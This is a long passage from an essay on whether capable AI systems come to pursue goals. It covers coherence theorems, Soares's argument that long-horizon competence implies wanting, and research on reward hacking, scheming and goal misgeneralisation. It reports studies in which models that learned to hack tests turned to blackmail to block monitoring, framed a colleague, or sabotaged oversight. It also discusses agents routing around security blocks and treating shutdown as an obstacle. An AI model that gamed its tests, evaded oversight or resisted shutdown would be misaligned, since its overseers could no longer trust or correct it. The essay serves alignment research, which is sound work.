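Suppose, as Grace does, that an agent has real preferences about outcomes. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that the coherence argument still fails, because the theorems people cite do not establish the link it needs between avoiding losses and maximizing expected utility. The results of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Bolker and Jeffrey show when an expected-utility formula can represent preferences, but they do not concern avoidable losses. Dutch book arguments, which show how a bettor with inconsistent probabilities can be made to lose for certain, constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, which are worse than some alternative in one respect and better in none, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

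Thornley focuses on completeness. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither, and may still prefer neither when a dollar is added to the egg. If they had been exactly indifferent, the extra dollar would have made them prefer the egg. Thornley calls this kind of lack of preference a preferential gap, and an agent with even one such gap can't be represented as maximising expected utility.

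Gaps do seem to allow a money pump. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar, and swaps them for the album, since it doesn't prefer what it has. It then swaps the album for the egg alone, since it doesn't prefer the album either, and ends up a dollar poorer. Unlike the pizza customer, though, this agent didn't prefer what it was offered in either swap, so it could have refused either one without giving up anything it liked better.

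Thornley therefore proposes a policy of never choosing an option you like less than one you have already turned down. Under this policy, the agent that gave up the egg and the dollar will keep the album when offered the egg alone. If the agent knows in advance what trades are coming, can reason backwards from them, and has transitive strict preferences, the policy never forces it to act against a preference. To see why, suppose it has passed up A and must now choose between B and C. It would have passed up A only if at least one of them was no worse than A. If B is worse than A, the policy requires it to take C. The agent can't prefer B to C, because then C would also be worse than A and the agent would have kept A.

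Doubts about completeness may also weaken the case for other axioms. In the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book of money-pump arguments for the axioms, the arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that preferences are complete.

Shah answered that there are coherence theorems on any ordinary use of the term, and proved a small one. Let A(x, y) be the amount an agent would pay to move from situation x to situation y. Suppose no cycle of moves ever extracts a positive total from the agent. Then if A(x, y) and A(y, z) are both positive, A(z, x) must be negative, because otherwise whoever took the agent from x to y to z and back to x would make a profit. Thornley accepted the proof, but pointed out that it only rules out circular preferences, which is a much weaker result than expected-utility maximisation. The proof also assumes completeness, because it gives the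 agent a price for every move. By the end of the exchange they agreed on the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake. *Let's look for coherence theorems* later made the disputed claim precise and proved it false in general.

Incomplete preferences are compatible with strong goals. An agent that can't rank eggs against albums might pursue either as hard as it can. Thornley's result raises the possibility that a competent agent could have no preference at all about certain matters, perhaps including whether it finishes a task or is switched off, and that no money pump would force it to form one.

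### The cost of consistency

The philosopher Adam Bales doubts that an advanced AI system would make itself unexploitable. *Summary*, Harris's short account of Bales's paper *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, gives the example of companies, which face fierce competition yet often let their boards decide by majority vote. Suppose one director ranks three plans Z, X, Y, another ranks them X, Y, Z, and a third ranks them Y, Z, X. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Each director is consistent, but the board has the same circular preferences as the pizza customer, and companies with such boards do not go bankrupt because of it.

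Bales gives several reasons why a highly capable system might remain inconsistent. An inconsistency does harm only if someone can exploit it, and most opportunities for a money pump never arise. Perfect consistency also offers little protection, since people who lose money on the stock market usually lose it to someone better informed. Computing the choice that maximises expected utility across all possible situations is intractable, so a system that tried would have less computing power left for learning about the stock market. These points bear on Omohundro's argument, because he expected an AI to remove its irrationalities only where the trade-off was acceptable.

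Repairing circular preferences also has a drawback that the agent itself would recognise. To become consistent, the pizza customer has to give up one of the three preferences, such as preferring mushroom to onion. The customer will then sometimes pay for a pizza that, by their current preferences, is the wrong one.

Bales argues that an agent could be completely immune to exploitation and still not be a utility maximiser, because it can violate continuity without ever facing a guaranteed loss. Such an agent might pay a penny to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of some outcome it dreads, and still pay a penny if the risk were a thousand times smaller. This may be reasonable when the stakes are extreme, though it looks odd. Like Shah, Bales adds that knowing an AI maximises something would not help anyone predict its behaviour unless they also knew what it maximises.

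The comparison with companies is suggestive at best, since a board can't redesign its members. Still, Bales's case against expecting perfect consistency is convincing. He leaves room for a more modest claim, that advanced systems may approximately avoid exploitation in the situations where they are likely to meet it, such as dealing with people. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly concludes that an agent that starts with some goals will face some pressure to become more coherent. The strength of that pressure depends on how often incoherence sets back the agent's goals.

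### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, makes an argument that doesn't rely on axioms. People had asked why those who predicted goal-seeking AI hadn't changed their minds, given that language models didn't seem to want much. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares (2023) answered that the models of the time were also bad at long tasks such as novel engineering projects, and that the two observations were more or less the same fact.

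Soares reasons that a long task in the real world will run into obstacles nobody foresaw. A system that changed its aim after each one would rarely finish, so a system that reliably finishes must keep returning to the same target. He says that a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A chess program that wins however its opponent moves wants checkmate in this sense. People don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

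Soares adds, with less argument, that a system's target may not be the one its developers intended. Early humans behaved as if they were trying to have as many descendants as possible, but the later invention of contraception showed that people had wanted various other things that used to lead to children. A system that excels at removing obstacles and has a slightly wrong target will treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

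The link between finishing long tasks and working around unexpected obstacles is hard to dispute. Soares himself calls it almost tautological, so it proves little on its own. It shows that a successful agent pursues the goal of its task while doing the task. To resist shutdown, an agent would have to keep pursuing that goal after the people in charge had withdrawn it.

### Asking for one step at a time

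Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RL from human feedback, stressed this distinction in his reply. A system may be very good at answering "Which action would maximise X?" without wanting X. One way to test this is to ask it which action would maximise Y. If it answers that just as readily, it knows which actions lead to which results, and the person asking supplies the aim. Arguments for AI risk assume that people cannot control or test what a system wants, so they lose most of their force if people can change what it wants by changing the question.

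Christiano also complained that Soares had made his own view hard to test. Models were already managing longer and longer tasks, and Christiano argued that if they did so without developing stubborn aims of their own, this should count against Soares's theory. Soares, he said, hadn't identified a task that would require such aims. Christiano did expect more capable systems to be more likely to want things, but because of how training rewards them, not because of the length of the task.

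Defenders of Soares answer that nobody can get a complete plan for a hard task in advance. Suppose a project has 40 points at which events could go one of two ways. A plan that covered every case would need 2⁴⁰ branches, or about a trillion. Research is even harder to plan, because a surprising result may change which questions are worth asking. So the system has to keep planning as events unfold, and it goes from advising on the project to steering it.

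But a user can ask the model after every event what should be done next, and the model can answer each time without having the project's outcome as a goal. An agent's scaffolding does much the same when it returns each result to the model as new input. Training can also work step by step. For a six-month project, a person might review the system's work an hour at a time and rate how promising each step looked. A system trained on those ratings would learn to take steps the reviewer approves of, rather than to finish the project at any cost. It might also be less effective, since a reviewer will mark down a good step whose value they can't see.

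This objection is a good argument against the idea that success on long tasks requires hidden, unchangeable goals, but it is less reassuring about security barriers. When a model that only suggests next steps is placed in a loop that carries them out, the combined system keeps returning to its target after setbacks. If the model is asked what would get some tests to pass, and nobody has mentioned the network policy, the best answer may be a way round the network block. The goal would be visible and easy to change, but somebody would have to notice the problem first. Having a person review the steps helps only if that person understands them well enough to refuse one.

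A critical reviewer, writing beneath Soares's essay, accepts the link between long tasks and wanting but describes three ways the link could turn out to be harmless. A system might want both to finish its task and to act with integrity, and put integrity first when the two conflict, as many people do. It might want things in a way that never makes betrayal look attractive in new situations. Or people could decide not to build systems that pursue long-term goals on their own, despite the commercial pressure to build them. The reviewer thinks all three possibilities face serious difficulties, but faults Soares for not discussing these possibilities.

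### Do simple tests of persistence predict performance?

Researchers can test part of Soares's claim by measuring whether agents that cope well with changes and setbacks also succeed at longer tasks. Brown, Du Toit and colleagues looked for this relationship in *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (NeurIPS 2025). They hypothesised that persistence, dexterity and adaptability develop before the ability to work alone on long tasks, and wrote programs that generate simple tests of each of these three traits. They then compared agents' scores on these tests with their scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix bugs in real software projects.

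Scores on a simple adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, correlated with SWE-bench scores at r = 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Three other tests had correlations above 0.8. One test that takes an agent only about ten steps correlated strongly with many that take hundreds. Brown and colleagues correctly predicted SWE-bench scores from the simple tests, but with large error bars, and they suggest testing more models.

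These results fit Soares's view that adapting to change is a large part of succeeding at long tasks. They fit equally well with the more ordinary explanation that better models do better at everything. If the adaptability test and SWE-bench each correlated at 0.975 with general ability, and had nothing else in common, they would still correlate with each other at about 0.95. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare models of similar general ability that differ in adaptability, or train one model to be more adaptable and see whether it gets better at long tasks.

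Being able to adapt is also different from wanting an outcome. An agent that adjusts when the rules of a small puzzle change has shown that it can find another route, but this doesn't establish whether it would keep looking after its user called off the task. A high score on SWE-bench doesn't establish that either, because the benchmark scores agents on finishing tasks and never tests whether they stop when told to. Fixing a software bug is also a short task compared with the engineering projects Soares had in mind.

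### What survives

The coherence argument holds only for a system that already has preferences about outcomes and loses something by being inconsistent. Such a system will probably become more consistent in pursuing those outcomes. The long-horizon argument supports a firmer conclusion about behaviour during a task. Any agent that reliably finishes long tasks must be good at finding other routes when the obvious one fails, and it can apply that skill to a deliberate block as readily as to a broken server.

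Whether the agent stops at the deliberate block depends on its preferences, which the theorems do not determine. The coding agent that reports the refused download and waits may be coherent, with a utility function that ranks following the company's rules above passing the tests.

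## Which parts of training make a model pursue goals?

If no theorem determines what a capable system will prefer, its preferences must come from how developers build it. A language model first learns to predict text and later learns from rewards, and these two stages push it towards goals in different ways.

### A cast of characters

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes a short story completed by the base model of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. A network can't predict text like this well unless it represents what Linda and David want and believe. The same network can also continue a politician's speech or a quarrel on a web forum, where the goals are different.

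Several writers, including the pseudonymous janus in 2022, have concluded that a base model is best understood as a simulator. It resembles a physics engine, which has no goals even when it simulates people who do. On this view, a larger base model should portray goal-seeking characters more convincingly without settling on a goal of its own. Scaling up pretraining would then improve a model's capability to pursue whatever goal its input supplies, but not necessarily its propensity to pursue a goal that nobody supplied.

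The persona account extends this view to post-training. Marks and colleagues propose that the base model can portray many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about that character, so the model becomes more like someone who would give that answer.

Some of the Assistant's apparent goals may come directly from fiction. Researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, an unfinished sentence about not revealing a secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips", a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal.

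It is unclear whether the Assistant character is the only part of the system with goals. At the other extreme, the network might have goals of its own and play the Assistant as an actor plays a part. In a case between these extremes, a company trains a model to keep users engaged, and the network learns to switch to whichever character holds a user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it.

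The evidence is mixed. Outside the chat format, post-trained Claude models mostly continue text as a base model would, which is evidence against a hidden goal-seeker. But in one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message in which a coin toss decided between a task the model tends to prefer and a harmful one. It wrote that the coin favoured the preferred task 88% of the time and the harmful one 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal odds, so post-training had apparently affected even text the model wrote as the user.

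The persona account makes no firm prediction about what more post-training will do. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without a persona, since networks trained from random weights have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without imitating human games. Marks and colleagues expect that a massive increase in post-training would give goals outside the persona more opportunity to develop. However, they hadn't noticed the account becoming a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

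### How reward strengthens a route

Reinforcement learning differs from text prediction because it scores results. The basic policy-gradient update is

θ ← θ + α (R − b) ∇ log π(a | s).

Here θ stands for the model's weights, π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in situation s, and R is the reward that followed. The baseline b is usually the average reward, and α sets the size of the change. The gradient, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more likely. An action therefore becomes more likely if its reward was above the baseline and less likely if it was below, whether or not the designers meant to reward that action.

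Suppose developers ask a coding model to make a program's tests pass, and give it a reward of 1 whenever they do. The model can repair the program, which works 30% of the time, or exploit a flaw in the tests, which works 90% of the time. Let p be the probability that it chooses the exploit, and let a single weight control it through p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The gradient is then 1 − p for the exploit and −p for the repair. The baseline cancels out on average, which leaves

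average change in θ = α [p × 0.9 × (1 − p) − (1 − p) × 0.3 × p] = 0.6 α p(1 − p).

This is positive whenever the model sometimes takes each route, so training keeps strengthening the exploit. With α = 1 and p starting at 5%, the exploit becomes as likely as the repair after about 42 average updates, and its probability reaches 95% after about 83. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns reward in a way the task's designers did not intend.

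The result depends heavily on the starting value of p. If p starts at one in 10,000, the exploit needs about 16,700 updates to become as likely as the repair, and if p starts at zero, it stays there. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) similarly argues that many real models probably finish training without learning hacks that would have earned them more reward, because they never tried them.

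Long tasks add a reason to persist. If the only score comes at the end, the same reward multiplies the gradient for every action in the run:

θ ← θ + α (R − b) Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ),

where hₜ is everything the model has seen up to step t. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability q, and after a failure the model tries again with probability c. Its chance of finishing is q / [1 − c(1 − q)]. If q is 0.2, a model that tries again half the time finishes 33% of its tasks, and one that tries again 90% of the time finishes 71%. Giving up earns nothing, so training increases c.

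When a barrier blocks every legitimate route to the goal, only runs that get past the barrier earn a reward, so training strengthens the actions in those runs. Developers can change this by giving partial credit s for stopping and reporting the problem, and by subtracting a penalty k for each attempt. If reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and an attempt succeeds with probability q, one more attempt raises the expected reward only if q(1 − s) is greater than k.

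Reinforcement learning can also produce a cruder kind of persistence, in which an agent keeps to actions that suited an earlier task. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) measured this by replacing agents' tasks with new ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the behaviour more common in all three test environments. It also reduced the network's attention to the words of the task. A training method that contrasted different tasks reduced the problem and raised success in unfamiliar settings by between 4.1 and 12.7 percentage points. An agent that behaves this way isn't strongly directed at its current goal, but to a user who has just changed the instructions, it may look as persistent as one that is.

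### When hacking spreads

Reward hacking matters more if it spreads beyond the tasks where a model learned it. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether it does in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model with downloadable weights. During training, they gave the model 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and hinted at ways to pass the tests anyway. In the runs where the model learned to hack, it did so almost every time by the end of training.

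They then looked for misalignment in unrelated situations. An automated auditor put the model through a range of scenarios, and two further tests gave it a motive for serious misconduct. In one, it could use blackmail to block a new system for monitoring it, and in the other, it could frame a human colleague to expand its own role. Misalignment rose as the model learned to hack, and the hacking models' overall misalignment scores were between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that never learned to hack showed no such increase.

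A change to the instructions, called inoculation prompting, prevented most of this misalignment. In another set of runs, the model was instructed that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. These models also hacked, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that never learned to hack. Marks and colleagues compare the technique to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which produces a good actor, whereas praising the child for real bullying produces a bully.

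*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found a related effect when a small model learned from examples of hacking instead of from rewards. The model hacked less afterwards if the training instructions asked for the hack. Instructions unrelated to hacking worked much worse. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models hacked almost every time while an instruction asking for the hack was present during training, and hardly ever once it was removed. The method may not work everywhere, since Jose and Stastny mention another team's replication that found no measurable benefit.

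Before reinforcement learning, they also trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model then spoke approvingly of hacking, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, higher than the models that had never seen the documents. Evidently, a model's stated opinion of an action is a poor predictor of what it will learn from doing it.

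Jose and Stastny suggest that such documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one, such as the link between hacking and bad character. This fits poorly with the persona account, which implies that teaching a model facts about the Assistant should also shape the Assistant's character.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found stronger support for this idea in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). When they rewarded o3-mini for bad answers on narrow subjects, such as car maintenance, it became misaligned much more broadly. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad answers and found an internal feature that represented a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature in the original model caused misalignment, and suppressing the feature in the misaligned versions reduced it.

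However, reward hacking on real coding tasks did not produce broad misalignment in their experiments, though it increased deception and sabotage of oversight. How far the effects of hacking spread therefore seems to depend on the setting. Jose and Stastny's setting was artificial, because wrong tests and hints made hacking unusually attractive. Both studies measured misalignment, not goal-directedness, but they are evidence that rewarding one kind of conduct can change how a model tends to behave elsewhere, including how readily it disables oversight.

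### Learning a different goal

Before language models became agents, researchers were already asking how a network might acquire unintended goals. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) described learned optimisation as one way this could happen. Training searches for weights that score well, and it might find a network that itself searches, comparing options against an objective represented inside it. That objective might differ from the one the developers trained for.

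A network can also learn the wrong goal without any identifiable search inside it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. They still avoided obstacles well, but they had learned to go right instead of to get the coin.

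Goal misgeneralisation means low reward in a new environment combined with behaviour that is better described as that of an agent pursuing some goal than as that of a device with no goal. This definition is close to Dennett's criterion. In later work (*CoinRun*, 2023), an agent trained in the usual way reached the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may only reflect skill at avoiding hazards.

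More varied training largely fixed the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them throughout the level.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to open chests with keys in mazes where keys were scarce. When they made keys plentiful, the agent routinely collected them all before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys earned nothing. It had come to pursue an instrumental goal for its own sake. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that people can introduce the same mistake through reward functions, which often mix what people want with what they believe will help them get it.

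### Does the number of possible goals matter?

Some researchers argue that training is likely to produce unintended goals because there are so many possible ones. Joe Carlsmith made a version of this counting argument about scheming, which is when an AI hides its real aims so that it can pursue them later. A model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still behave well during training. Since there are more possible schemers than non-schemers that would earn high reward, training should be more likely to produce a schemer, other things being equal.

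In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that, by the same reasoning, neural networks would never learn anything useful. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. More than 10^430,000,000 rules fit those problems perfectly, and almost all of them give wrong answers to most other addition problems. The network still learned to add, because training doesn't select rules at random.

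The result of counting also depends on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if one chooses the line's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one chooses its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one chooses its midpoint at random from anywhere in the circle.

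Defenders of the counting argument answer that one should count settings of the weights rather than rules. Simple rules correspond to more settings, so this version correctly predicts that networks generalise. But it depends mostly on simplicity, so it needs some reason to think that unintended goals are simpler than intended ones. A better reply is that a sufficiently capable scheming model would behave well in training whatever its goal, so varied examples might not correct it as they corrected the CoinRun agent.

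Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. That seems too confident, since refuting one argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. Still, the counting argument is weak evidence about which goal a model will have, and no evidence about whether it will have one, because it assumes a system with long-term goals.

### Is reward itself the goal?

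Bengio and colleagues expect a smart enough agent to pursue its reward signal. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning generally won't produce agents that care mainly about reward. He means agents that would reliably choose the reward if they had to choose between getting it and finishing the task.

Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later work out that the button changes how it behaves, but training has never strengthened decisions to seek the button. A robot with the goal of tidying also has a reason to avoid pressing the button, since doing so could change that goal.

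One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal that is also the only red object around, training favours going to red objects as much as it favours seeking reward.

This is a good argument against assuming that a trained system must pursue reward. It is less persuasive for language models, which learn about reward from pretraining text before reinforcement learning starts. If a model sometimes reasons about how to get reward, training can strengthen that reasoning, just as it strengthened the exploit in the two-route example. Turner acknowledged in the essay that he hadn't yet analysed the effect of pretraining.

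*The behavioral selection model* argues that several motivations could earn maximum reward. A model might seek reward itself, behave well so that it stays in use for some later purpose, or have several narrow motives that together produce the rewarded behaviour. A model that wanted only to write correct code would earn less than any of these whenever a test was wrong. More varied training should favour the general motivations, because narrow motives suited to old tasks won't cover new ones. This is a theoretical reason, without measurements to support it, to expect goals to become more general as reinforcement learning expands. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that this account leaves out how a system's motivations might change when it reflects on them.

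### What developers choose

Developers also have reasons to want goal-directed systems. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith gave three reasons to expect agentic planning, which he defines as making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, based on models of the world.

Carlsmith gives most weight to the usefulness of planning. Selling a product or running an experiment involves choosing actions for their likely results, often with little opportunity for trial and error, so a system that can't do this will be of limited use. The available techniques may also favour planning. The cheapest way to automate many tasks may be to train a general planner and adapt it to each one, even if some of the tasks don't need planning. Carlsmith compares this to people who want tables but can make them cheaply only from flammable wood, so they end up with flammable tables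 even though they would have been just as happy with fireproof ones.

The remaining reason is that systems may start to plan as they become more sophisticated. Training a system hard enough on another task, such as predicting text, might produce planning inside it that its designers neither expected nor noticed. Carlsmith departs here from the simulator view, in which the goals belong to the characters in the text.

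Carlsmith warns against assuming that AI systems need an ability just because people use it for the same task, since such predictions have a poor record. He also points out that planning doesn't have to happen in one model. A company could replace its chief executive with several systems that together pursue profit, though none does so alone: one to propose plans, another to predict profits and a third to judge whether people would find the plans legal and ethical.

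The spread of AI agents since 2021 has mostly borne out the argument from usefulness. That argument supports goal-directedness "by default" in the sense that developers will choose it. The argument from available techniques supports the same sense more weakly, because developers choose the method and accept the planning that comes with it. Only the argument from sophistication implies that planning could arise without anyone intending it, and there is less evidence for that. Pretraining gives a model the ability to portray goal-seekers whether or not anyone wants it to, but it takes an input or further training to make the model portray one.

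Reinforcement learning can produce both intended and unintended goal pursuit. Developers intend the model to pursue its task, but they may not intend the route it learns, the persistence that end-of-task scoring encourages, or a substitute goal. Training the CoinRun agent to win a game gave it a goal, but it learned the wrong one, running to the right, because its developers always put the coin in the same place.

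## How goal-directed are current models, and does it increase with scale?

Models tested in 2025 usually worked towards the goals in their instructions, but most of them used less than their full ability. It is less clear whether larger models are more goal-directed. The most direct measure covers only eight models, and the studies that compare models of different sizes measure something else, such as how consistent a model's preferences or mistakes are. The best evidence of change comes from long runs, in which newer models stick to an assigned goal better than older ones.

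### Separating effort from ability

The first formal measures of goal-directedness did not separate effort from ability. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's criterion into a number. They compare how well an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal, with whatever level of competence fits best, and by assuming that it chooses at random:

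MEG = E[log P(action, if pursuing the goal)] − E[log P(action, if choosing at random)].

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, and E is the average over the system's actual choices. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting goal-seeker also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, so the average log probability it gives the mouse's choices is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Under random choice, the average is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

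A mouse that badly wants the cheese but has a poor sense of smell might also go the right way 80% of the time, and it too would score 0.19. The score also depends on which goals the observer considers. If a system's goal can be to perform whatever actions it performs, every fully predictable system gets the maximum score, which is the same problem as Shah's twitching robot. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by considering only goals about the environment, not about the system's own actions. They tested the measure only in a small grid world. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera proposed a measure that is easier to compute, based on whether a policy is close to optimal for many reward functions that reward only a few outcomes. They too tested it in toy environments.

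Everitt and colleagues correct for ability. Their score is

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (achievable performance − random performance),

where achievable performance is what the model would manage if it fully used the skills it shows on separate, smaller tasks. A score of 1 means full goal-directedness and 0 means that the model did no better than chance.

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure it as often as it likes, but every measurement contains random error. Two blocks picked at random have an average combined height of 15 cm. With three blocks to choose from and perfect knowledge of their heights, the average would be 16.25 cm. Suppose, for illustration, that a model measures well enough when measuring is its only job to build towers averaging 16.1 cm,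 but its towers actually average 15.7 cm. Its score is

(15.7 − 15) / (16.1 − 15) = 0.64.

A clumsier model whose measurements would allow only 15.6 cm, and whose towers average 15.6 cm, scores 1.

In the first of the other tasks, the model divides blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible. In the second it also builds the towers, and in the third it does both without being told the heights. To test resistance to distraction, Everitt and colleagues replaced 20% of the building actions with random ones and sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. They ran eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks. To estimate how well each model could perform, they measured its errors on the separate skills and ran 10,000 simulations of a model that made those errors but otherwise chose as well as possible.

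Most of the models were not fully goal-directed, even on these modest tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall somewhat short on the two tasks that required measuring, though the margin of error was too large to be sure. Scores were low mainly because every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but moved on after measuring each one once.

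High ability did not guarantee a high goal-directedness score. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building an arrangement they were given, but when they had to choose the arrangement first, they did no better than the other models. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests the score reflects something about the model and not just the task. But that order did not closely follow the models' skills. This is evidence against a simple link between capability and goal-directedness, although eight models from three companies are too few to rule one out.

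Encouragement had a moderate effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model built taller towers when told to "really go for it" and shorter ones when told "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother", especially with five blocks. But even with encouragement, its towers were shorter than its measuring skills allowed.

The method assumes that models make a full effort on the small tasks. If a model was careless on those tasks as well, it would seem less able than it is, and its score would be too high. A low score may also reflect a competing goal. For example, a model that stops measuring early might be pursuing brevity because its developers trained it to keep its answers short. Everitt and colleagues measured only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt.

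The scores come from queries made in March and April 2025, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The evaluation also had to leave out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before acting, because they kept inventing the environment's replies. Leading agents now reason this way. The same method could be applied to newer models.

### A wrong map or a missing goal

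Arghal and colleagues addressed the problem of ability by examining the model's internals in the maze tests described earlier. Their agent, GPT-OSS-20B, made the best available move 97.3% of the time in 7×7 grids and 78.7% in 15×15 grids. Its accuracy also fell from 100% in grids without internal walls to 66.6% in the most maze-like ones.

Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. The agent was therefore responding to where the goal was, unlike the CoinRun agent that had learned to run right. The maze agent was easier to distract with an object that looked like a goal. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% when there was no key.

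The agent does worse in harder mazes, but these results don't show why. Its pursuit of the goal might weaken, or it might lose track of where things are. The probes help distinguish these explanations. Even in the largest grids, they placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average, so information about the goal was still present when the agent went wrong. As described earlier, more than half of the wrong moves made sense on the map the probes recovered.

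That average combines very different results for easy and hard mazes. The recovered map accounted for 88.4% of wrong moves in grids with few walls, but only 37.4% in the densest grids. Most errors in the hardest mazes therefore remain unexplained, and they could come from poor planning or from weak pursuit of the goal. Some wrong moves would also match the map by chance, since there are only four possible moves.

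Overall, the agent's moves also fit the recovered map slightly less well than the real maze, with 82.5% of them optimal on the map and about 87% optimal in the maze. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to requiring the probes to pick one square for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate squares, the moves fit the recovered maps better than the real maze, but allowing more candidates also makes more moves count as correct.

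They also looked for plans in the model's activity, using a small decoder to predict its moves. The decoder predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time from activity just before the model began to reason, and 66.5% of the time from activity just after. It predicted five moves in a row correctly at most 7.3% of the time, using activity from before reasoning, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The model's activity apparently contained some information about its route several steps ahead, though the decoder could extract little of it.

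Knowing whether an agent's errors come from a poor map or a weak goal helps predict how its behaviour will change as models improve. If the map is the problem, a better model could become much more effective at reaching the goal without its goal becoming any stronger. Arghal and colleagues studied one fairly small model, so their results do not show whether this happens with scale.

### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

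*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared models across a wide range of sizes. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, changing the order of the options to reduce the effect of wording.

They then looked for circular preferences like those of the pizza customer. If a model answered at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a circle, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. A utility function also predicted the answers better as models grew. Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome x an average utility μ and a variance σ², and calculated the chance of preferring x to y as

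P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average utilities are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Two further tests are closer to goal pursuit. In the first, Mazeika and colleagues described 20 situations in which one state was more likely than another to lead to a good outcome. The larger the model, the more closely the value it placed on each state matched the value of the outcomes likely to follow. In the second, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The share of answers that named the option with the highest utility also grew with scale, to more than 60% for the largest models.

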